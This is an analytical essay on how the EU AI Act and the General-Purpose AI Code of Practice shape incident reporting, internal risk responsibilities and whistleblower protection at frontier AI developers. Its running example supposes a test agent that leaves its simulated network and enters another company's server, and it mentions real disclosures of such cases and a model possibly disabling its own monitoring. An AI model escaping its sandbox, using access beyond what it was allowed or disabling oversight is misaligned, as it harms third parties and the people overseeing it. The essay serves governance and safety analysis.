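# Risk Culture, Staff Concerns and Incident Reporting in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

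## What the Code is, and how a duty to report incidents can silence staff

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, Safety and Security, is for the small number that build the most advanced models, and it contains all of the Code's provisions on staff warnings and incident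 reports.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a company should find, measure and reduce the large-scale risks of its models. Most of the chapter is about testing and safeguards, but part of it concerns people. As CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises that part, companies should foster a healthy risk culture, let employees challenge decisions about risk, remind them periodically of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliate against anyone who takes a concern to the authorities.

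Besides these promises, companies have a legal duty to report serious incidents caused by their models to the Commission, which can fine them for breaking the rules. The duty is meant to ensure that the authorities hear of accidents. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to care what an engineer types into a chat channel, because the message may later show what the company knew and when.

### Which companies and models the rules cover

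The AI Act places its duties on the "provider". Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The provider can be based outside the EU, for example in California. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models explains that "placing on the market" has a broad meaning. It includes offering a model through a programming interface or as a download, and can include internal use if the company needs the model to deliver a product or service to others.

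Two thresholds classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of wide harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on the model. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the higher threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Openly releasing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does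 not exempt the provider at this level.

In July 2025 CSET placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class, though their makers have since replaced all four. Providers who follow the Code must always assess four risks for models in this class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. This matters a good deal for incidents inside laboratories. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points to the same exclusion in Article 2(8), on the scope of the whole Act.

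### What Article 55 requires, and what counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the article with its recitals, gives the four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
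- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act requires providers to send it incident reports "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The Code sets deadlines, and the shortest is two days, for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

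Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. Suppose a researcher at a company that has signed the Code is reading the logs of a test. The test asked an agent, a program in which a model takes actions on a computer by itself, to break into a simulated network. The logs show that the agent left the simulation and entered another company's server. The researcher cannot tell whether the agent copied anything, whose data the server holds, or whether the other company has noticed. This example is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed real cases of this kind in 2026.

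| Harm listed in Article 3(49) | When the agent's intrusion would qualify |
|---|---|
| "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | If it stopped, for example, a hospital's systems and a patient suffered for it |
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | If the server helps to run something like a power grid, and the disruption is irreversible as well as serious |
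| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Possibly, if the agent reached personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in EU law |
| "serious harm to property or the environment" | If it damaged the company's systems badly enough; whether copying data harms property is unclear |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column depends on facts that the outside company has and the researcher lacks. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act also leaves many of the terms in this definition undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not clarify them for model providers, because it expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. Two honest people could therefore look at the same log and disagree about whether the company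 has anything to report. If the agent only looked around and left, the event is at most a near miss, and Article 3(49) does not cover it.

The Act covers agents. The European Commission confirms in its online answers about the Act that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system, and that the rules for both apply. It is less clear whether the reporting duty applies before a model is released. The duty applies if the agent ran on a model that the company already sells in Europe, but if the model was unreleased, a lawyer can argue from the research exclusion that the duty never arose. However, recital 115 of the Act refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and Article 55 also covers risks from development. Samwald and colleagues likewise have signatories manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release.

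The exclusion has an advantage because it is part of the definition, while a recital only helps to interpret the articles. But excluding everything before release would be hard to reconcile with a law that requires providers to notify the Commission and evaluate their models before release. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle this authoritatively. Until it does, the company in the example has a reasonable argument for staying silent. This matters because dangerous tests often involve unreleased models.

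### The Code's legal standing

Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and provides for a public assessment of whether a code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission gave the Code a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025 and left the AI Board, which represents the member states, to make its own assessment. The Board agreed, so under Article 55(2) a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard.

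That reliance does not carry a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would take adherence to the Code as compliance with the law. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers one, but Article 55(2) reserves it for harmonised standards. The EU's legislators confirmed this when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Recital 41 of the Council of the EU's text (2026), they describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. The same amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding executive measure. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change in Article 56(6). Under the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence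 is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could follow every measure and still be found in breach.

Most of the large Western developers have signed. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that accept all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. An earlier version of the page listed 28 full signatories. The list has since lost eight names and gained one, but the large developers appear in both versions. The total is a poor guide to the safety chapter's reach, because many of the 21 do not build models above the 10²⁵ threshold.

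Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either.

In practice, signing the Code changes how the AI Office treats a company. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the advantage of signing for that chapter. Signatories can withdraw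 at any time, which would end their commitments under the Code but not their obligations under Article 55.

### Fines, dates and the meaning of "voluntary"

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one above a turnover of €500 million, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The same limits apply to a provider that ignores a formal request for documents or information, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material.

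When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take into account any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. The article does not specify how much weight those commitments carry, or whether they raise or lower the fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported an expectation that signatories would face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. That is a natural reading for a company that kept its commitments, but one that ignored them could hardly count on a smaller fine.

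The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission promised that for the following year, the AI Office would presume good faith and work with signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice, rather than treat them as in breach. The power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

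The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and merely helps providers meet those they already have. This is formally correct, since the duty to report a serious incident comes from the AI Act and binds Meta, which did not sign the Code, as much as OpenAI, which did. But while signing is voluntary, the choice has legal consequences. It determines what the regulator will check, how much a company must explain and, possibly, how large a fine it will pay. Lawyers call such instruments soft law because they are not binding but can shape how the authorities apply binding law. The Code also affects non-signatories, since CSET expects it to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will look for in any alternative.

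The Code's commitments about staff have even weaker support in the Act. Article 55 mentions neither risk culture nor retaliation, and the Commission says in its own answers on the Act that the law "does not require any particular internal governance within the company". Meta's complaint therefore has some basis here. The counterargument is that recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a provider might mitigate systemic risk, so the Code elaborates one way of performing a real duty. These points can both be true, but together they create an awkward situation for employees. Fines under Article 101 are for infringements of the Act. If a signatory breaks its promise of a healthy risk culture, the Commission can ask questions and give it less credit, but to impose a fine it would have to show that the lapse also breached the Act. Failing to report a serious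 incident is itself a breach of the Act, so a fine for that doesn't require this extra step.

### How the duty can work against candour

Without a reporting law, the researcher's note about the agent's intrusion is an engineering record, used mainly to help colleagues fix the fault. Under the AI Act, the note may also fix the moment from which "undue delay" runs, and the Commission can demand to see it. Because fines depend on intent or negligence, a clear written warning that managers neglected is among the most damaging documents a company can have in its files. Even a well-meaning lawyer who reads Article 101 carefully will see that the company is legally safer, at least in the short run, if staff write fewer alarming sentences.

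Legal filtering means softening, rerouting, delaying or withholding safety information inside a company because that information could have legal consequences. It can happen at four points between the log and the AI Office.

1. The worker does not write the concern down, or softens it. The researcher rings a colleague instead of opening a ticket, or records "unexpected network activity" where the log shows entry to another company's server. No one has to order this. A remark in a training session that regulators may one day read every message could be enough.

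2. Lawyers take over the channel. The discussion moves from a tracker that the whole safety team can read to a closed thread under the legal department, partly in the hope that lawyer–client confidentiality will protect it. Engineers running similar tests next door may never learn that their simulation has the same hole.

3. The company classes the event below the reporting threshold. The disruption was not irreversible, there is no proof that the agent opened personal data, and the model was not yet on the market. Each of these conclusions may be defensible, and each becomes easier to reach if nobody asks the outside company what it found on its server.

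4. The report goes out late or thin. The company waits until its investigation is complete, then sends an account that is accurate in every sentence and leaves out the researcher's view that the same thing could happen again tomorrow.

These effects add up. If a nervous employee softens the first note, the low classification looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the file, and the reviewer can approve it in good faith.

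Some of what looks like filtering is necessary care. A first reading of a log is often wrong. If a company told the AI Office that its agent had stolen customer records when the agent had only reached a login page, it would mislead the regulator and needlessly alarm another business. Because the company can be penalised for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, its lawyers have good reason to check the facts before it responds. The logs may contain names or passwords from the outside company's server, which data protection law restricts the researcher's employer from sharing. They may also show how the agent got in, which the company should not circulate widely until the vulnerability is fixed. Lawyers can speed up reporting too, since they are more likely than an engineer to recognise that an event is reportable. They can correct the outgoing report as much as accuracy requires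 without filtering the warning, provided that the researcher's first note stays on file unaltered and someone with the power to stop the test reads it promptly.

The law also gives companies reasons to keep records and report incidents. Incomplete answers to the Commission can bring a fine, so keeping few records is also risky, and a concealed incident that comes out later will have lasted longer and look more serious. The Code's recital on incident reporting states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". It adds that information about the run-up to an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company knows that one has occurred, so signatories need ways to document it beforehand. These are sensible but limited answers to the problem, because a recital in a voluntary code gives no immunity. The Commission can still use the facts in a report to prove an infringement,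 and an injured company can still sue over them. Thorough records of near misses also leave more for others to find.

Which of these pressures is stronger inside an AI developer is an empirical question. A motive for legal filtering does not show that it happens there, or that the AI Act increases it. Both are hypotheses to test. Supporting evidence would include internal messages that express plainly more concern than the report that followed, long gaps between a first alert and a decision to notify, or staff accounts of being told to keep concerns off the record. Prompt reports that preserve the engineers' own doubts would be evidence against filtering. The first of the four points is the hardest to check from outside, because a concern that nobody wrote down leaves no document for the AI Office to request.

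## Who must answer for systemic risk inside the company

Under Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Measures 8.1 and 8.2 matter for legal filtering because they affect how many people see a warning before someone tones it down, and whether any of them is free to object.

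### Four responsibilities, five levels

Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories divide them among five levels of the organisation:

1. the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body;
2. the management body in its executive function;
3. operational teams;
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, if the company has them;
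5. external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if the company has them.

The Code uses "management body" to mean both the people who run a company and those who supervise them. These groups sit on two separate boards in a German company and correspond roughly to the senior executives and the outside directors in an American one. The term "independent body" leaves room for unusual structures such as councils or trusts, but the Code's glossary defines independence only for outside evaluators. A company that sets up its own council therefore has no fixed test of independence to meet.

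Signatories may divide the responsibilities to suit their structure. Measure 8.1 also describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient, with a lighter version for smaller firms.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the optional route | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more independent bodies | One supervisory board member may hold it |
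| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, with managers under them | No lighter version |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research, products or other core business that creates the risk | At least one executive has the task; the text does not repeat the ban on a second role |
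| Assurance | Giving the board evidence on whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and, as appropriate, outside auditors | The supervisory board members periodically assess the process themselves |

The lighter version is for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. It may rarely apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code, includes a statement in which the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. However, the EU's size limits also depend on turnover or assets, so a start-up with a hundred employees, a lot of investors' money and hardly any revenue could qualify. In such a firm, the head of research might also monitor the risks of that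 research.

A company that follows the optional route satisfies Measure 8.1 if the arrangement is appropriate to the risks of its models. It must still show that it complies with Article 55 of the AI Act, because no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Each signatory describes its division of responsibilities in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that explains how it manages systemic risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. The AI Office receives the full text within five business days of the company approving it, while the public may get only a summary. The relevant pages are not difficult to write, since METR's *Example Safety and Security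 Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, already includes a section on responsibilities, covering oversight through assurance. METR does not consider the template state of the art.

### What resources the responsible people get

Under Measure 8.2, the management body oversees how staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge are allocated to the people with these responsibilities. The amounts need only be "appropriate" to the risk. The Code is more specific about the teams that test models, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

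With enough computing power, the chief risk officer's staff could rerun the test in which the agent entered another company's server and see whether it gets out again. Access to information matters even more, because it determines whether they read the log itself or a summary by the team that ran the test. A risk officer with twenty analysts and a large budget could still have to rely on that summary.

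### The "three lines" model

The Code's structure closely resembles the "three lines" model, which banks and many other large companies use to organise risk management. The people who run the business own its risks and form the first line. Risk managers and other specialists, who support and challenge them, form the second. Internal auditors form the third. They are independent of management, check everyone else's work and report to the board. The Code does not mention the model, but its ownership, monitoring and assurance roles match the three lines, and its oversight role matches the board's. About two and a half years before the Code appeared, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) described how AI companies could adopt the model. Both texts use the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the chain of managers below the executives.

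The origin of the model is unclear, but Schuett traces the first explicit mentions to 2003, one of them in a report by Britain's financial regulator. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

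The evidence that the model works is much weaker. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. Research on internal audit alone is more encouraging but limited. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than those of unaudited units, but this is only evidence of what managers believe. The model also failed to prevent several corporate scandals, though those companies may have implemented it badly.

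The case for dividing responsibility this way at AI developers therefore rests mostly on plausibility. One argument is that it closes gaps. When an agent breaks out of a test, the testing team may assume that the security team will call the other company, and vice versa. Naming an owner makes this less likely. Another argument is that it keeps the board informed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells them how far they can trust the risk officer's reports.

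Critics of the model, most of whom have studied banks, reply that risk-takers still earn more by taking risks, and that the specialists who should challenge them are often too close to them or know too little. Some fear that the model creates a false sense of security because, in a line Schuett quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The criticism most relevant to candour is that risk managers may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them.

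AI developers face a further difficulty because few people know both auditing and frontier models. A company can recruit auditors from its own safety team, but they may then review safeguards they recently helped to design. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reported little evidence that anyone provided assurance about the governance of AI developers, as opposed to particular models and security controls. Good documentation is also not enough to control risk. The paper cites the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

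The model is still worth having despite these problems, since a company with no named risk owner or auditor would have most of them too, and fewer people in a position to notice them. But a completed table shows only that a signatory has the posts.

### Who should hear of the intrusion, and who can overrule whom

Suppose the researcher's company has adopted the optional route in full. The researcher tells the manager of the testing team, who tells the head of research. As the owner of the risk, the head of research also manages the response if the event turns out to be a serious incident. This is practical because the head of research can stop the test the same afternoon and knows who built the simulation. But the head of research also runs the department that caused the intrusion.

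The chief risk officer should also hear about near misses, which the Code's glossary defines as situations in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss can be grounds for the company to reassess its Framework or update the model report it gave the AI Office. The board committee should hear about near misses because it can hardly supervise a process without knowing when that process fails. The internal auditors do not need to hear the same day, but they should be able to find the event in the records later.

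These are inferences from the four roles. The Code sets no deadline for passing a warning up inside the company, has no list of events that must reach the committee, and gives no one a veto. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but the measure does not specify who decides. If the chief risk officer wants to halt all tests of this kind and the head of research refuses, the chief executive will presumably settle it. The auditors can only report and cannot overrule anyone.

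The board can overrule the chief executive, and in most companies can dismiss them, but this power is not fully secure. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who they reportedly felt had withheld important information from them. After protests from staff and the public, Altman returned and most of those directors left. Schuett uses the case to warn that directors depend heavily on what executives tell them, but acknowledges that many details are not public and that an internal audit function might have made no difference.

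### Where the legal department stands

Measure 8.1 does not mention the legal department. In the three lines model, Schuett counts lawyers among the supporting specialists if they only advise, and among the risk owners if they are responsible for compliance.

In practice, advice can easily become a decision. A lawyer who writes a memo on whether the intrusion meets the definition in Article 3(49) is advising the head of research. If the lawyer concludes that it does not and closes the ticket, the lawyer has made a decision for which the Framework still holds the head of research answerable. The same thing happens when a busy executive always accepts the legal department's classification.

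A company could appoint its general counsel, the head of the legal department, as the executive who monitors systemic risk. Under the optional route, this executive must not be responsible for research, product development or other core business that creates the risk, and a general counsel normally runs none of these. The appointment would therefore meet the wording on independence, though the AI Office might object that it was not appropriate. The rule protects the monitor from commercial pressure, but it does not address legal caution. A general counsel with no interest in a launch date can still have strong professional reasons to keep the written record short.

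### Whether a concern can get round a manager or a lawyer

The structure can help a good deal when a manager wants an incident played down. Suppose the head of the testing team tells the researcher to record "unexpected network activity" because a launch is three weeks away. If the chief risk officer's staff read the test logs themselves, the softened wording hardly matters, because they will see the access to the other company's server anyway. The chief risk officer does not run the product and does not have to defend its launch date.

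A researcher raising a warning will find it harder to bypass a company lawyer, because the chief risk officer, the chief executive and the directors all share the company's interest in avoiding a fine. A company can hardly deny knowing about a warning that its board committee has discussed, so a careful lawyer will want to review the warning most closely just before it reaches the committee. This is also when the researcher most needs it to pass unchanged. Directors have a reason to want the unedited version, since they may later have to answer for a concealed incident, but they cannot ask for it if they do not know it exists.

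The way a chief risk officer is paid can weaken their independence. Measure 8.1 separates the monitor's duties from those of the people who build and sell the models, but it doesn't require their bonuses to be kept separate. A risk officer whose bonus depends on revenue, or whose savings are mostly in company shares, has much the same interest in launching a model as the head of product. The Code mentions incentives only among its examples of a healthy risk culture.

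The chief risk officer's job also normally depends on the chief executive. In Schuett's version of the model, the risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and so can take a dispute with the chief executive to the committee. Measure 8.1 neither requires this second reporting line nor protects the risk officer from dismissal. It expressly gives a reporting line to the board only to those who provide assurance.

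Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and audits are slow. Gomez and colleagues describe yearly audits as the norm for high-risk areas, and even a rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks. The company's first report to the AI Office is due within days, so auditors will rarely be in time to correct it. They can discover afterwards that it left out information in the log. They can also interview staff, which is one of the few ways to learn of a concern that nobody wrote down. Gomez and colleagues favour a team of internal and external auditors under an internal head of audit. A purely internal team can appear to lack independence, and a purely external one needs access to secrets that the developer may not want to share outside the company.

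The most serious gap in Measure 8.1 is that it does not entitle researchers to speak to the chief risk officer, the auditors or the committee. Warnings therefore ordinarily still go through a manager, who may want to narrow them. Schuett proposed that internal audit serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Staff would have more reason to trust it than a department under management, and dangerous technical details would stay inside the company. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors, and Measure 8.1 does not include it.

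A signatory could close much of this gap by adding a few sentences to its Framework. It could let any employee take a warning and the original log to the chief risk officer or the head of audit, and let both officers go to the board committee without approval from the chief executive or the general counsel. It could also give the committee sole authority to set the two officers' pay and to dismiss them. Because the AI Office receives each Framework unredacted, it can check which companies have made these promises and ask the others why they have not.

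## The promise to promote a healthy risk culture

Committees and risk officers rely on people in the company to warn them about risks. Measure 8.3, the last part of Commitment 8, is about whether people do so. It takes up less than a page of the final text by Samwald and colleagues and covers leadership, open disagreement, staff surveys, internal reporting channels and retaliation.

### What signatories promise, and what is only an example

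Under Measure 8.3, Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and will take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The rest of the measure lists seven "examples of indicators", with "and/or" before the last one.

The Code's wording is looser than summaries such as CSET's, which tend to present the items on this list as things that companies should do. Promoting a culture means making an effort, so a company that tried and failed has arguably kept its promise. The promise to "ensure" is stricter, but it covers only people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1, who may not include the researcher who found the agent's intrusion. It also concerns their judgement rather than anyone's freedom to speak.

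This looseness is probably deliberate. The Code's glossary says that "including", in any form, introduces the minimum required items. Measure 8.2 uses "will include" before its four kinds of resources, so a signatory must provide all four. Measure 8.3 calls its seven indicators "examples", so a signatory may pick some of them or devise others.

The list still has some force, because a recital requires readers to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company that did badly on all seven indicators could hardly claim to be promoting a healthy culture. A company that does well on six but has dismissed someone for writing to the AI Office is a harder case, because the text leaves it room to argue that its culture is healthy on the whole. The AI Office would probably, and rightly, reject that argument.

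### The seven indicators

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's Framework clearly to staff. An email from the chief executive would count, though staff will probably learn more from what happens the first time a warning delays a launch.

2. The company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk and lets people challenge them. The researcher could argue in a meeting that all similar tests should stop until someone has fixed the simulation. Nothing in the item obliges the head of research to reply.

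3. Staff who assess and reduce risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. A testing team whose bonuses depend on the launch date would fail this.

4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework. The indicator is the favourable finding, so merely holding a survey is not enough.

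5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports. This is the only indicator that concerns what a company does with a warning once it has one.

6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website. An outsider can check this easily, because there is a date and a document. The item does not prescribe what the policy must contain.

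7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risk.

Tone, challenge and incentives closely resemble the indicators that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, published for banks in 2014. Unlike the rest of the list, the surveys and the use of channels are evidence of how staff respond. A company can send the email, publish the policy and write a fair bonus scheme, and its engineers may still not raise their concerns.

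### What the item on retaliation covers

The last item is the longest and the most precise, and a worker who thinks of contacting the AI Office should read it closely.

The promise protects "any person" whose information comes from work-related activities for the signatory, which is broad enough to include contractors, interns and former staff. An outside evaluator hired by the signatory to test a model would probably also qualify. Someone who tests a public model on their own initiative would not qualify, because they do no work for the signatory.

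The information must be about systemic risks from the signatory's models, but it need not show that anyone broke the law. This is an advantage over the EU's whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to reports of infringements. The researcher cannot tell whether the agent's intrusion is a serious incident that the company must report. This doesn't matter under Measure 8.3, because an agent that leaves its simulation and enters a stranger's server bears on cyber offence and loss of control, two of the risks that every signatory must assess. The item would not cover a complaint about unpaid overtime.

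The person must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. A researcher who honestly misreads a log is still protected, unlike one who invents a log. Motive is irrelevant, so a worker with a grudge can qualify. The test works less well for predictions, such as a warning that the next model will probably be able to disable its own monitoring, because there is not yet a fact to be right or wrong about. It would be sensible to consider whether the evidence behind the prediction was genuine, but the item refers only to the "veracity" of information.

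Retaliation here covers direct and indirect harm, such as dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. Including legal action is important because a company could otherwise leave a former employee's career alone but sue them for breaching a confidentiality agreement.

It is less clear whom the person may tell. The item protects anyone "publishing or providing" information "to competent authorities". On a narrow reading, "to competent authorities" applies to both verbs, and a worker who goes to a newspaper has no protection. On a broad reading, it applies only to "providing", and publishing is protected wherever it happens. The broad reading fits ordinary usage better, since people do not normally publish things to an authority. The drafting history also gives it some support, because the word "publishing" was absent from the previous draft and must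 have been added for a reason. However, it would be odd to extend protection so far with one word and no conditions, when the same sentence sets conditions on much else. The narrow reading is the safer one for a worker to assume until the AI Office clarifies the point.

### Warnings to managers, evaluators and the press

Suppose the researcher tells the head of the testing team about the intrusion and argues for stopping the tests. Three months later the researcher gets a poor performance review that mentions a lack of commercial judgement. The review could count as retaliation under the last indicator if the researcher had written to the AI Office, but a warning to a manager does not qualify. On a literal reading, neither does a draft email to the AI Office, even if the company discovers it and fires the researcher before it can be sent.

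This is a serious omission, because most warnings start inside the company. Three other indicators partly make up for it. A company that allows staff to challenge decisions can hardly punish them for doing so. Surveys could show that staff are afraid of their managers. If staff use the reporting channels and their reports lead to action, that would be good evidence that speaking up is safe in practice. But these indicators describe the company as a whole and do not guarantee protection to any individual, so the researcher with the poor review gains little from a survey in which nine out of ten colleagues said they felt comfortable.

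As a result, a worker who expects retaliation is better protected after going to the regulator than after going to a manager, so a cautious worker might skip the manager. Companies would generally prefer to hear concerns first, and the AI Office might prefer that too, since it would otherwise receive more warnings that no colleague had checked. A signatory can correct this by adding one sentence that extends its own policy to anyone who raises a concern internally.

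Another gap is that an employee who passes a concern to an outside evaluator has told neither a manager nor a competent authority. This matters in practice because contact with the evaluator METR is part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. For evaluators who publish unwelcome findings themselves, the relevant part of the Code is its measures on evaluation, which deal with independent testers. The last public draft had signatories refrain from legal or technical retaliation against these testers as long as they followed rules such as not using their findings as a threat.

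Disclosures to journalists are covered only if the broad reading of "publishing" is correct. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because details of how an agent escaped could help others repeat it, and a regulator must keep such details confidential. The case is weaker if the regulator has received the warning and done nothing, a situation Measure 8.3 does not address.

### How a separate commitment became an example

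Every draft of the Code had a separate provision to protect whistleblowers. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) appeared in November 2024. The second followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Risk culture, by contrast, was absent at first and later became a binding promise.

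| Version | Risk culture | Staff who warn the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | No measure on it | A separate measure: reporting channels, "appropriate" protections, and notice of an AI Office mailbox once one exists |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Signatories "are encouraged to" promote it | A separate commitment: firms with more than 50 employees follow the main duties of the whistleblower directive; smaller firms are encouraged to do something similar |
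| Third draft, March 2025 | Signatories "shall" promote it; five signs of success | A separate commitment: no retaliation against any worker who informs the authorities, and yearly notice of the mailbox, if there is one |
| Final text, July 2025 | Signatories "will" promote it; seven indicators | No separate commitment; retaliation and yearly notice of the company's policy are two of the seven indicators |

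The drafters explained their early changes in notes that identify those who requested changes only by group. After the first draft, various participants wanted the Code to repeat the most important duties in the whistleblower directive. The second draft did this, and other participants then objected. They feared that a summary would differ from the directive's exact wording and leave companies unsure which text to follow, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). Several small companies and civil society organisations wanted to keep a reference to the directive. The drafters compromised by moving the reference to a recital, and the final Code still has one there.

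Another complaint was that the directive does not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. In response, the third draft included a promise of non-retaliation that applied to signatories of any size. Its drafters called the promise "modest" and derived it from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk in Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act.

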